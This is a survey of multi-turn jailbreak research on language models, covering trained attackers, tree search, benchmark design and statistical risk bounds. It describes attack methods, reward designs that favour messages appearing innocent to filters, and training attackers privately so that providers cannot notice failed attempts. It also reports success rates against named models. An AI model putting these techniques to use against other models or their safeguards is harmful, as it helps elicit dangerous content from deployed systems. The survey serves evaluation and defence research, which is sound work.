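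With five tries per goal instead of one, DialTree's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 71% to 96.5%. If every try at every goal had a 71% chance of success, five tries would give 99.8%, so a few goals seem to be much harder than the rest. Filtering the messages and replies reduced DialTree's success only modestly. Llama Guard 3 lowered it from 81.5% to 76.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and ShieldGemma, the most effective of the three filters tested, lowered it from 83% to 61.5% on Gemma-2-9B.

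This comparison may understate how well the earlier methods work. It gives X-Teaming a 48% success rate on GPT-4o, while Rahman and colleagues reported 94.3%. The difference is mainly because they allowed ten attack plans per goal and this comparison allows a single attempt. *MT-JailBench* deals with the problem of separating the effect of an attacker's strategy from that of its search budget.

All twelve targets date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. The more lasting result is that an attacker trained only against a model with 1 billion parameters succeeded against much larger models from several companies. This suggests that the models share weaknesses, perhaps because their developers use similar safety training. Someone could also train an attacker entirely on a private copy of a small open model, where no provider can notice the failed attempts or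 block the account. Testers can train on a small model too, but an attacker trained this way has had no chance to learn the peculiarities of a large model, so its failure is only weak evidence that the large model is safe.

### What one judge leaves uncertain

GPT-4o judged whether each attack in the table succeeded. Guo and colleagues had three members of their own team rate 132 message-reply pairs from 30 dialogues. The team's ratings agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.747 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. This is substantial agreement, but the sample is small and the raters knew the project.

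A different classifier, HarmAug-Guard, supplied the reward during training. Using separate models reduces the risk of reward hacking, where an attacker learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes instead of eliciting harmful responses. HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests in one benchmark.

The tests cut off most targets' replies after 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A top score therefore shows that the model had begun to comply fully, but not that the complete answer would have been correct or useful to a criminal. The judge also scores each message-reply pair on its own, so it can miss harm spread over several replies.

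In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same attacks on GPT-oss-20B in three ways. ActorAttack succeeded on 88.3% of AdvBench goals when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, on 19.2% according to HarmBench's classifier, and on 6.5% according to a language-model judge. Many of its conversations had drifted to harmless subjects, which the target had no reason to refuse. When the researchers trained an attacker with "no refusal" as the reward, it learned to ask entirely benign questions.

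### Planning every message in advance

SEMA, the attacker that Feng and colleagues built, writes all its messages before the target answers any of them, which makes the search much smaller. With 100 possible messages, there are 10^10 five-message plans. An attacker that reads the replies must choose a message for every sequence of replies it might see. If the target either answers or refuses each message, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices and 100^31 = 10^62 possible strategies. The best of these is at least as good as the best fixed plan, because an attacker can ignore the replies, but it may be far harder to find.

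SEMA also uses GRPO, with a reward that depends only on the last reply:

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Alignment measures whether the reply still addresses the original goal. Risk, detail and alignment are each scored from 0 to 1. A reply with risk 0.8 and detail 0.6 gets a reward of 0.7 if alignment is 1, but only 0.07 if the conversation has drifted and alignment is 0.1. Unlike DialTree's reward, this one gives partial credit.

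SEMA averaged 80.1% on AdvBench across three targets with one try per goal, 33.9 points above the best earlier method. But the researchers trained it on 80% of AdvBench's goals and report results on all of them, so its 75.0% on HarmBench is a better guide to its performance on new goals. The comparison with adaptive attackers is fairest on GPT-4.1-mini, because most of them interacted with that model while writing their messages. On AdvBench, SEMA scored 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini and Crescendo scored 48.5%, so an attacker can succeed often without reading the target's replies. GPT-oss-20B was harder to attack. SEMA and Crescendo both scored 15.1% against it on HarmBench goals when a language model judged the replies. Russinovich and colleagues had similarly found that replayed conversations worked on easy tasks and failed on hard ones.

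### Rewarding each turn and each word

*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) deals with sparse reward by splitting the attacker into two policies. The high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation and writes a short guide to the next move, such as a persona to adopt. The low-level policy, which never sees the goal, turns the guide into a message.

The high-level policy receives a reward at every turn, equal to the harmfulness of the target's reply minus the harmfulness of the attacker's own message. A reply scoring 0.8 earns 0.7 if the message scored 0.1, but only 0.1 if the message scored 0.7, which encourages messages that look innocent to a filter. A second model, the critic, learns to predict future rewards, so a message that gets a harmless answer can still be reinforced if it makes harmful replies more likely later.

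For the low-level policy, Belaire and colleagues mask each word and recalculate the reward to estimate how much that word contributed. They also mask words in pairs, because a sentence that urges both mutiny and theft is still hostile if only one of those words is masked.

In their tests, the target received either the whole conversation or only the latest message. This made a large difference for some earlier methods. WildTeaming scored 65.0% on Llama-3.1-8B when the target received only the latest message, but 10.3% when it received the whole conversation. A test that hides the history can therefore greatly overstate an attack's success. With the full history, the hierarchical attacker scored 62.5% on that model. On GPT-5.4-mini, the newest target in any of these studies, it scored 41.0%, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier method. An attack counts as successful in these figures if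 harm appears within five turns of one conversation, although the researchers label the figures ASR@5.

Training only the low-level policy, without the hierarchy, gave 31.2% on Llama-3.1-8B in the latest-message setting, compared with 75.2% for the full system. The hierarchy helps in this design, but none of these studies compared it directly with DialTree's tree.

### Searching without training

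An attacker can also search thoroughly without any change to its weights. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, used Monte Carlo tree search on models that accept both images and text. Each round has four steps:

1. Selection: follow the tree from its root, favouring branches that have scored well, to a conversation with untried continuations.
2. Expansion: send a new message, with or without an image, and record the reply.
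3. Simulation: continue the conversation for a few more turns to see where it leads.
4. Backpropagation: pass the final score back up the tree, so that it influences the next selection.

The evaluator scores all the replies so far on a scale from 1 to 5, which the algorithm rescales to between 0 and 1. The score therefore reflects partial progress and harm that accumulates over several answers. The search can also return to an earlier turn that the target has already answered, which Crescendomation can't do. This depends on the target being frozen, because a tester can rewind a conversation by deleting text but can't undo a stored note that way. The researchers used the search to produce training data for a safety filter, and obtained 756 unsafe dialogues from 348 harmful goals after screening.

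X-Teaming splits the attack between four roles, filled by GPT-4o and another language model. A planner writes varied attack plans, an attacker carries each one out, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, an optimiser rewrites the last message. In the main tests, Rahman and colleagues allowed 10 plans of up to seven turns for each goal, with up to four rewrites per turn. Their 96.2% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, required higher limits of 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites. On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra multi-turn safety training, increasing the number of plans from 10 to 40 raised the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%.

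DialTree uses most of its compute once, during training, and then averages fewer than three messages per goal. X-Teaming repeats its computation for every goal, but its users can change its instructions without retraining.

### Online and offline methods

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by whether and how they learn from the target model. The prior-only methods don't query the target and use fixed test cases or a language model's general knowledge. The offline method fine-tunes an attacker on a target's responses to 140,000 existing conversations. The online method, EMBER, uses reinforcement learning on the target's responses to the attacker's own messages, as DialTree does.

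They tried these methods on three tasks: making a model retract a correct answer, making it forget a preference the user had stated, and jailbreaking it. The online method had average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% respectively, using a few thousand queries to each target. The offline method needed 10 to 100 times as much data and averaged about 10%, 0% and 13%. However, its dataset can be used for many tasks, whereas online training starts again for each one. On the retraction task, fixed test cases found almost no failures in most newer models, but online training still found failures in them.

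The online averages come from two versions of EMBER, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. The averages of 45%, 19% and 77% match the published tables only if the better version is counted for each target. On jailbreaking, the one-message version averaged 77% and the two-message version 35%. Longer attacks are harder to learn, and the researchers suggest that credit assignment is one reason. EMBER used a 4-billion-parameter attacker and no branching tree, so the result doesn't contradict DialTree's, but it shows that extra turns can make a trained attacker worse.

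EMBER also tended to settle on one pattern that worked and repeat it with small variations. That raises the success rate but finds only one weakness. Training separate attackers on different examples produced different patterns, some of which rarely worked on the other examples.

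## MT-JailBench and what makes multi-turn attacks succeed

A five-turn attack sends the target five messages, so it has five chances to draw out a harmful reply. If a single message succeeds with probability 0.1, at least one of five independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. A five-turn attack that works 40% of the time therefore does no better than sending one message in each of five new conversations. If the attacker may run ten five-turn conversations, the right comparison is with 50 single messages, at least one of which would succeed 99.5% of the time.

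The formula overestimates success over repeated tries because some goals are much harder than others. If attacks succeed 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, the single-try success rate is still 10%, but ten tries succeed on only 45% of goals instead of 65%. Arithmetic therefore can't correct for unequal budgets afterwards, so the attacks have to run under the same limits.

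### Five attacks under the same limits

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, is a benchmark built for this purpose. It splits every attack into five parts:

- Strategy: the overall plan, such as a persona or a route from background questions to the real one.
- Prompt generation: writing the messages, either all in advance or one at a time after reading each reply.
- Refinement: rewriting a message that failed.
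- Flow control: deciding whether to continue, retry, go back, start again or stop.
- Evaluator: the judge that scores the replies.

The researchers rebuilt five attacks in this form: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker (a later name for ActorAttack) and FITD, which is modelled on the foot-in-the-door technique. They used 159 HarmBench goals, and for every attack Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages and GPT-4o was the judge. Under the generous limits, each attack ran in roughly its original setup, with up to 50 messages per goal. Under the tight limits, each was allowed ten messages, one strategy, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations were limited to five turns in both settings.

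Each attack also came with its own judging instructions. As a stricter test, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged the reply harmful under each of three different sets of instructions. The table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Generous limits, own judge | Tight limits, own judge | Tight limits, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
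| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack falls from first to third in the ranking and FITD from second to last, while Crescendo rises from last to second. On the other three targets (GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models), Crescendo ranks first under the strict conditions.

X-Teaming lost 25 points when its budget shrank, so much of its original score came from extra attempts. Fifty messages are enough for at least five runs at the smaller budget. If every goal were equally hard, five runs at 31.8% each would give 85%. X-Teaming reached only 56.6%, so extra attempts help much less on the hard goals. Crescendo's score hardly changed. Against GPT-4o it scored five points higher with the smaller budget, but that is a difference of eight goals and probably noise, so gaps of that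 size are weak evidence.

Nearly all of the drop in FITD's success rate came from the stricter judging rather than the smaller budget. On the same FITD replies, FITD's own judge gave a success rate more than twice that of Chain of Attack's judge, though the two mostly agreed about other attacks. A judge written for one attack may overstate that attack's success. Requiring three judges to agree is a reasonable correction, but all three are GPT-4o with different instructions, so it won't catch mistakes that GPT-4o makes regardless of instructions.

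A larger attack budget also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five harmless replies 23% of the time and at least one of 50 about 92% of the time. An attack with a large budget and a lenient judge can therefore look strong without producing any harmful replies.

### Which part does the work

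The researchers then replaced one part of Crescendo at a time with parts from the other attacks, testing against GPT-4o with 20 messages per goal. Changing the prompt generator made the most difference, and every replacement lowered the success rate. Changing refinement or flow control had moderate effects. The two strongest generators, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, read each reply before writing the next message, whereas the other three plan ahead.

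This is suggestive, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers simplified the parts to make them interchangeable. FITD lost one of its two repair methods, and Chain of Attack retried where it would normally have gone back a turn. They also tested the swaps on only one target. And SEMA, which plans every message in advance, does well after training, so the weakness may lie more in untrained planners than in planning ahead.

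They also asked whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies, like X-Teaming's, or can simply rerun the same one with more randomness. Rerunning the same strategy with a good generator worked about as well. Over 15 runs, Crescendo's generator had most of its successes in the first few, while X-Teaming's gradually reached about the same level. The list of strategies made X-Teaming's opening messages slightly more varied, but averaged over all turns, its messages were about as similar to one another as Crescendo's.

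MT-JailBench also tests CrescendoX, a hybrid that combines Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Under equal budgets, CrescendoX beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models, though its lead on Gemini 3 Pro was a single goal. Plain Crescendo did better on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30.8% against 24.5% for CrescendoX) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.4% against 18.2%). X-Teaming succeeded on one of 159 goals against Claude Haiku 4.5.

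All of these attacks are multi-turn. *MT-JailBench* shows how much budgets, judges and message-writing matter, but it can't show whether spreading an attack over several turns helps, because it has no single-turn attack with the same number of messages for comparison.

### The same messages in one prompt

One way to isolate the effect of multiple turns is to put the same user messages into a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 successful jailbreak conversations recorded by Scale AI's human red-teamers. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), uses fixed rules to merge the user's messages without the model's replies, and they tried three layouts. A GPT-4o judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.25 or higher counted as a success.

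| Target | Original conversation | One prompt, lowest to highest of three layouts | One prompt, best layout for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

With one try each, the single prompt and the conversation did about equally well. Each won six of the twelve comparisons, and the single prompt averaged 78.5% against the conversation's 76.8%. Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the single prompt wins by up to 17.5 points, but there it gets three tries to the conversation's one.

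The judging also favours merged prompts. The judge saw only the last reply of a conversation, but a merged prompt produces one long reply that answers every message, which gives the judge more text in which to find harm. The low threshold for success matters too. When only a perfect score counted, conversations did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average success rate of 25% against 20% for merged prompts. Merging also made the messages easier to detect: Llama Guard 3 passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 57–59% of the merged prompts, depending on the layout.

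Even so, the attack keeps most of its effect without any back-and-forth. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that pasting a whole Crescendo conversation into one message barely changed its effect. The result is limited, though, because the 537 conversations were successes that people had already found. Neither column counts the effort that search took.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, distinguish finding an attack from repeating it. They took successful attacks and looked for the fewest final messages that still worked when sent in a new conversation, with the target writing fresh replies. For successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, these messages averaged 51% of the original length. For two-turn attacks, the average was 73%. A two-turn attack can only need one message (50%) or both (100%), so the last message alone must have been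 enough about 54% of the time.

These figures are probably a little low. The method accepts the shortest ending that works, and because replies are random, a short ending can succeed by luck. If every replay had a 50% chance of success whatever its length, half the attacks would seem to need only their last message. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates, and that the discarded turns may have helped the attacker work out what to ask.

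Evidence from trained attackers is mixed on whether extra turns help. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to get another AI agent past its guardrails. The peak success rate in training was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three. The single-message attacker had a larger token allowance but settled on prompts of about 70 tokens. Huang and colleagues' one-message attacker was better at jailbreaking than their two-message one, but they still found that later turns exposed failures that single messages missed.

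There is also evidence that the sequence of messages matters, as well as the number of attempts. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 multi-turn methods and reports controlled tests of some of them. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the harmful request across turns than on matched increases in conversation length or number of queries. Order seems to be part of this. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes how a message the model refuses early in a dialogue can work after some preparation. This is consistent with the M2S result, because a merged prompt keeps the messages in order. The preparation seems to matter whether or not the model replies in between, and the replies are most useful while the attacker is still looking for the right messages.

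### MultiBreak and the effect of selection

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a result in *MultiBreak* that looks much more favourable to multi-turn attacks. Their benchmark has 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. To build it, they had a language model write attacks, tried them on five target models, kept those that succeeded often, retrained the attack-writing model on them and repeated the process. A second model rewrote borderline cases.

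Song and colleagues compared the multi-turn attacks with single-turn prompts that a different system, ADV-LLM, wrote for the same goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five harm categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. They conclude that requests that look benign in one turn can become effective attacks over several.

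That may be true, but the two sets of prompts were selected differently. The multi-turn ones were in the benchmark because they had already worked. Suppose half of all prompts succeed 10% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. If a tester tries each prompt once and keeps the successes, the kept prompts will succeed 43% of the time on a second try, which is 13 points higher because of selection alone. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn scores has a similar effect, since some of those scores will have been low by chance.

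The measured success rate also depends on the judge. On one try against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the benchmark's success rate was 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o mini. People who checked a sample for that model agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time, although it had flagged 60% of the harmless replies. They agreed with the GPT judge only 13% of the time, because it missed most of the harm. For the newer Gemini and GPT models in the test, the GPT judge agreed with people about 90% of the time. A judge can therefore be accurate for one target and inaccurate for another, so using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models.

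M2S and MultiBreak disagree less than their headline results suggest. M2S compares the same messages in two formats and finds little difference when each format gets one try. MultiBreak compares selected conversations with unselected single prompts from another system, so it can't separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of selection.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of attacks gives each one the same goals, the same attacker model and the same total number of messages to the target, counting restarts, retries and anything sent while searching. With 50 messages per goal, for example, a tester could compare 50 single prompts, ten five-turn conversations, and ten such conversations with the messages in random order. If the ordered conversations succeed most often, the order of the messages matters.

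A multi-turn attack uses more tokens than a set of single-turn attacks with the same number of messages, because the target rereads the conversation at every turn. With 50-token messages and 450-token replies, the target reads 50 + 550 + 1,050 + 1,550 + 2,050 = 5,250 tokens in a five-turn conversation, but only 250 in five separate messages. Testers can't equalise both messages and tokens, so they should report both.

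The same judge should score every attack, see the same amount of text each time, and have been checked against human judgements on the targets in question. Prompts selected for past success need testing on new goals or new models. The number of goals also matters, because with 159 goals a measured rate of 25% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is at least as large as several of the gaps above.

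### Results on models from 2026

The most recent independent figures come from an October 2026 paper by Wei and colleagues. It shares two authors with *MT-JailBench* and used the same 159 goals, again with Qwen2.5-32B writing the attacks. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o scored a reply 5 out of 5, meaning that the reply fully carried out the harmful request. Each attack had five turns. If it failed, the researchers went back to its highest-scoring point, kept only the recent messages needed to reach that score again, and continued for up to five more turns.

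| Target | X-Teaming, five turns | X-Teaming, continued | ActorBreaker, five turns | ActorBreaker, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 33.9% | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 42.8% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 63.5% | 26.4% | 50.3% |

Five turns of X-Teaming succeeded 80.5% of the time on the older Llama-3.3-70B, so these newer models are harder to attack. They are still vulnerable, though, and an attacker model from 2024 with one short conversation per goal is a weak test. Continuing an attack roughly doubled or tripled its success on GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of that gain comes from extra messages, because finding the shortest useful history can take ten or more replayed messages that the turn count leaves out. Just continuing the failed X-Teaming conversation for five more turns raised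 the success rate on Luna to 22.0%.

Developers' own reports use different measures. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8, though its replies are sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. On a new set of multi-turn tests about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic rates that model as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, after updating its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance. These evaluations measure whether a model handled a conversation acceptably under Anthropic's policies and compare it with its predecessors, so their results can't be compared with the attack success rates above.

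## C3LLM and risk bounds over a distribution of conversations

An attack success rate describes only the conversations that one attack produced. A benchmark of 20 scripted five-turn attacks can reveal at most 20 harmful conversations, but an attacker could recombine its 100 messages into billions of others. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (ICLR 2026), by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Amazon, presents a method called C3LLM. It draws conversations at random from a space of that size and computes a confidence interval for the share that turn harmful.

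C3LLM bounds the probability of harm in a randomly drawn conversation, rather than asking whether a harmful conversation exists. The paper argues that in a large enough space, a harmful conversation can be found for any model, so its existence can't be used to rank models. The probability is more useful because it might be 2% for one model and 60% for another.

### Drawing a conversation

The method builds a separate space of conversations for each harmful goal:

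1. The researchers took 68 goals from HarmBench, 28 on chemical and biological harm and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, three language models thought of related people or books and wrote five questions about each, as in ActorAttack. The researchers kept 100 questions per goal, all related to it but less harmful than the goal itself.
2. They joined the questions into a graph. Two questions share an edge if their similarity, measured by comparing numerical representations of the text, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit leaves out unrelated pairs and the upper limit leaves out near-duplicates.
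3. A random process picks five questions in order and never repeats one.
4. The target answers each question with the earlier conversation in view. GPT-4o judges whether any of the five replies reveals what the harmful goal asks for.
5. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have 50 independent conversations, then calculate the interval.

Step 3 is a Markov process, so the next question should depend only on the current state. A ban on repeats seems to require the whole history, so C3LLM defines the state as the current question together with the set of questions already used. With no repeats, 100 questions give 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96, or about 9 billion, five-question sequences.

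They tried several ways of choosing the questions:

- Random node: pick any unused question, ignoring the edges. Each question also has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak prompt in front of it, so about two-thirds of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.8^5 = 67%).
- Graph path: follow the edges, so that each question relates to the one before. The sampler picks the last question first and works backwards. In one version, any question can come last. In the other, the last question must be one that closely resembles the harmful goal.
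- Adaptive with rejection: follow the edges, but react to refusals. If the target answers, neighbours at least as similar to the goal get a weight of 2.5 and the others a weight of 1. If it refuses, the weights swap.

For example, suppose the current question has four unused neighbours, two closer to the goal and two further away. The adaptive sampler moves closer with probability 5/7 (71%) after an answer and 2/7 (29%) after a refusal.

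### From 50 conversations to an interval

Suppose the judge finds harm in 35 of the 50 conversations. The observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, finds the limits by solving two equations:

P(35 or more harmful, if the true rate is p_low) = 0.025

P(35 or fewer harmful, if the true rate is p_high) = 0.025

The solutions are 0.554 and 0.821. If the true rate were below 55.4%, a result as bad as 35 out of 50 would occur less than one time in 40. Each tail is 2.5%, so this is a 95% interval, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

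The method assumes only that the 50 conversations are independent draws from the same distribution. The number of possible conversations doesn't appear in the equations, so 50 samples are as informative about 9 billion sequences as about 9,000. The interval is wide, though, at 27 points in this case, and halving it takes about four times as many conversations.

The interval bounds an average, which is easy to misread. C3LLM explains that an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 means at least 40% of the sequences can trigger harm. That is true if all sequences are equally likely, but "can" covers very different situations. For example, 40% of the sequences might always cause harm, or all of them might do so in 40% of runs.

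### Results for six models

The table gives the median interval across goals, in percent, for two of the sampling methods. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Chemical/biological, random node | Chemical/biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, random node | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.5–13.7 | 0–7.1 | 0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 2.8–20.5 | 19.5–46.7 |
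| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 10.1–33.7 | 8.6–31.4 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2–48.8 | 14.6–40.3 | 37.4–66.3 | 39.3–68.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 55.4–82.1 | 45.2–73.5 | 65.2–89.2 | 56.5–83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 21.2–48.8 | 72.1–93.5 | 54.3–81.3 |

The headline result, a certified lower bound of over 70% for the worst model, is the 72.1% for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. This figure is a median over 40 goals, so it doesn't bound the model's overall risk, and the lower bound was smaller for about half of the goals. The main experiment produced 68 × 4 × 6 = 1,632 intervals, and at 95% confidence up to about 80 of them could miss the true rate.

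Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 come out safest, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 riskiest. The sampling method affects the order of the last two and the size of some of the risks. Claude Sonnet 4's lower bound on cybercrime risk is seven times higher with adaptive sampling than with random questions and jailbreaks. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, an article by the Amazon co-authors with the same title as the paper, ranks the sampling methods by attacker capability, with random node lowest. But random node produced the most harm for DeepSeek-R1, presumably because the jailbreak prompts work on that model.

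Nova Premier is Amazon's own model, three of the six researchers work at Amazon, and the company funded the work with a research gift. The Illinois researchers ran the tests. They attribute Nova Premier's low risk largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content, so its score may reflect those guardrails as much as the model itself. The ranking may also be biased against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, the two riskiest models, because they were two of the three that wrote the questions. A model might be more likely to answer questions in its own style, though these two may just be less cautious both when writing questions and when answering them.

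The researchers think two patterns in the sampled conversations explain much of the harm. Some models refused a question on its own but answered it when it came among other questions, even ones that weren't directly related. Other questions were too vague to be dangerous alone, but earlier turns supplied the subject. Longer conversations generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

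The researchers also compared their bounds with two simpler tests: sending each of the 100 questions alone, and sending them as 20 scripted five-turn conversations. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question harm rate by more than five points in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and sampling method. Part of that gap comes from the extra messages. The bound exceeded the harm rate of the scripted conversations by more than five points in only 22 combinations. That count is probably too low, because a lower bound from 50 samples is well below the observed rate, but it suggests that scripted multi-turn tests are much less misleading than single questions.

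### What the bound does and doesn't cover

A C3LLM interval applies to one set of 100 questions, one rule for choosing among them and one judge. The judge's mistakes shift the bound. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations and caught every harmful one, a certified lower bound of 55.4% would correspond to a true rate of at least 50.4%. Missed harm matters more for models that look safe. If the judge missed half of the harmful conversations, an upper bound of 7.1% would have to be raised to 14.2%.

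A real attacker also has no reason to pick messages at random. Even the adaptive sampler, unlike Crescendo or DialTree, chooses from existing questions, and its only feedback is whether the target refused.

A high lower bound is therefore strong evidence of danger. If random conversations succeed at least 55% of the time, anyone who can send those questions can do at least that well, and an attacker who optimises can only do better. A low upper bound is weak evidence of safety, because it applies only to attackers who sample in the same way, and even they can succeed by sampling more. When none of the 50 conversations is harmful, the upper bound is 7.1%, and at that rate 50 more random conversations would produce at least one harmful reply 97.5% of the time. Limiting a determined attacker requires a bound that covers every attacker in a class, which Liu and colleagues attempt to provide.

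The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be acceptable, in their setting, for a third category of goals, general illegal activity. This seems too generous, because the model's median upper bounds there were 8.9% to 13.7%, a high rate to accept for conversations that steer towards a crime.

Sampling is also poor at measuring rare harm. In one example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, none of the replies sampled from a prompt at a low temperature was harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bound was zero. The paper's method instead explores the tree of possible replies, in which each branch adds a word or piece of a word. It uses the model's internal activations to steer the search towards harmful branches and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. If it finds one harmful opening with probability 0.0002 and another, on a separate branch,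 with probability 0.0001, the true probability of harm is at least 0.0003, because an opening that the judge marks as harmful stays harmful however it continues. Apart from any mistakes by the judge, this bound is certain instead of holding with 95% confidence. However, the method needs access to the model's internals and covers one fixed prompt, so applying it to conversations would take a lot of extra work.

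### Lumos

Because the result depends heavily on the distribution, testers need a precise way to write the distribution down. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with C3LLM, introduces a small programming language for this. A Lumos program describes how to draw one random test and what counts as a good result. Lumos then runs the program as many times as the tester wants and calculates the confidence interval, by Clopper–Pearson or another method.

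Their first example rewrites C3LLM's graph path for three turns. Three statements each sample a question, and the second and third must choose an unused neighbour of the previous question. The program sends the questions in order, each with the conversation so far, and records whether the judge found all three replies safe. To make the dialogue adaptive, the programmer changes only the rule for choosing the next question. After a refusal, the program picks a neighbour less similar to the goal, and otherwise it picks a more similar one. As Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, the program always follows this rule, whereas C3LLM's weights only make such moves more likely. The two versions define different distributions, so they could give different bounds for the same model.

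The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed, so Chaudhary and colleagues require every external tool to be stateless and unchanging. For instance, a judge built on a language model must open a fresh session for each run. The target must meet the same condition. An assistant that saved notes from one test conversation and read them in the next would violate it.

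Lumos also draws a doubtful conclusion from a sound interval. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether models that read images could answer questions about driving scenes. One question was whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. Qwen2-VL answered correctly 78–88% of the time in clear weather but only 3–10% in heavy rain. They describe this as a critical safety failure with a probability of at least 90%. But the model's mistake was to advise against a turn that it could have made safely, and they note that rain can make it overly cautious. The interval bounds only the rate of wrong answers, so deciding whether those answers are unsafe takes a separate judgement.

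They also tested whether models would reveal a private email address. They sampled 50 prompts for each specification and used a separate verifier to bound the probability of a leak over all possible replies to each prompt. Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of leaking the address. When they instead sampled one reply per prompt with the default settings, the model kept the address private at least 94% of the time. The bound therefore depends on how the replies are generated as well as on which prompts are sent.

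### Forecasting the worst of many queries

C3LLM estimates an average over conversations. A company that handles billions of requests may care more about the worst of them, since a single successful harmful request can cause serious harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small sample of queries to estimate how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set.

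A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000, the query's elicitation probability is 0.001, but a single test will almost certainly make it look safe. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that users send.

The forecast relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each query, the researchers turn the elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the following relationship is approximately true:

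log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend the line to larger n.

Under the equation, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the top probability by the same proportion. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A tester who had tried only 1,000 queries could therefore predict the higher risk at 100,000, even if every reply so far had been a refusal.

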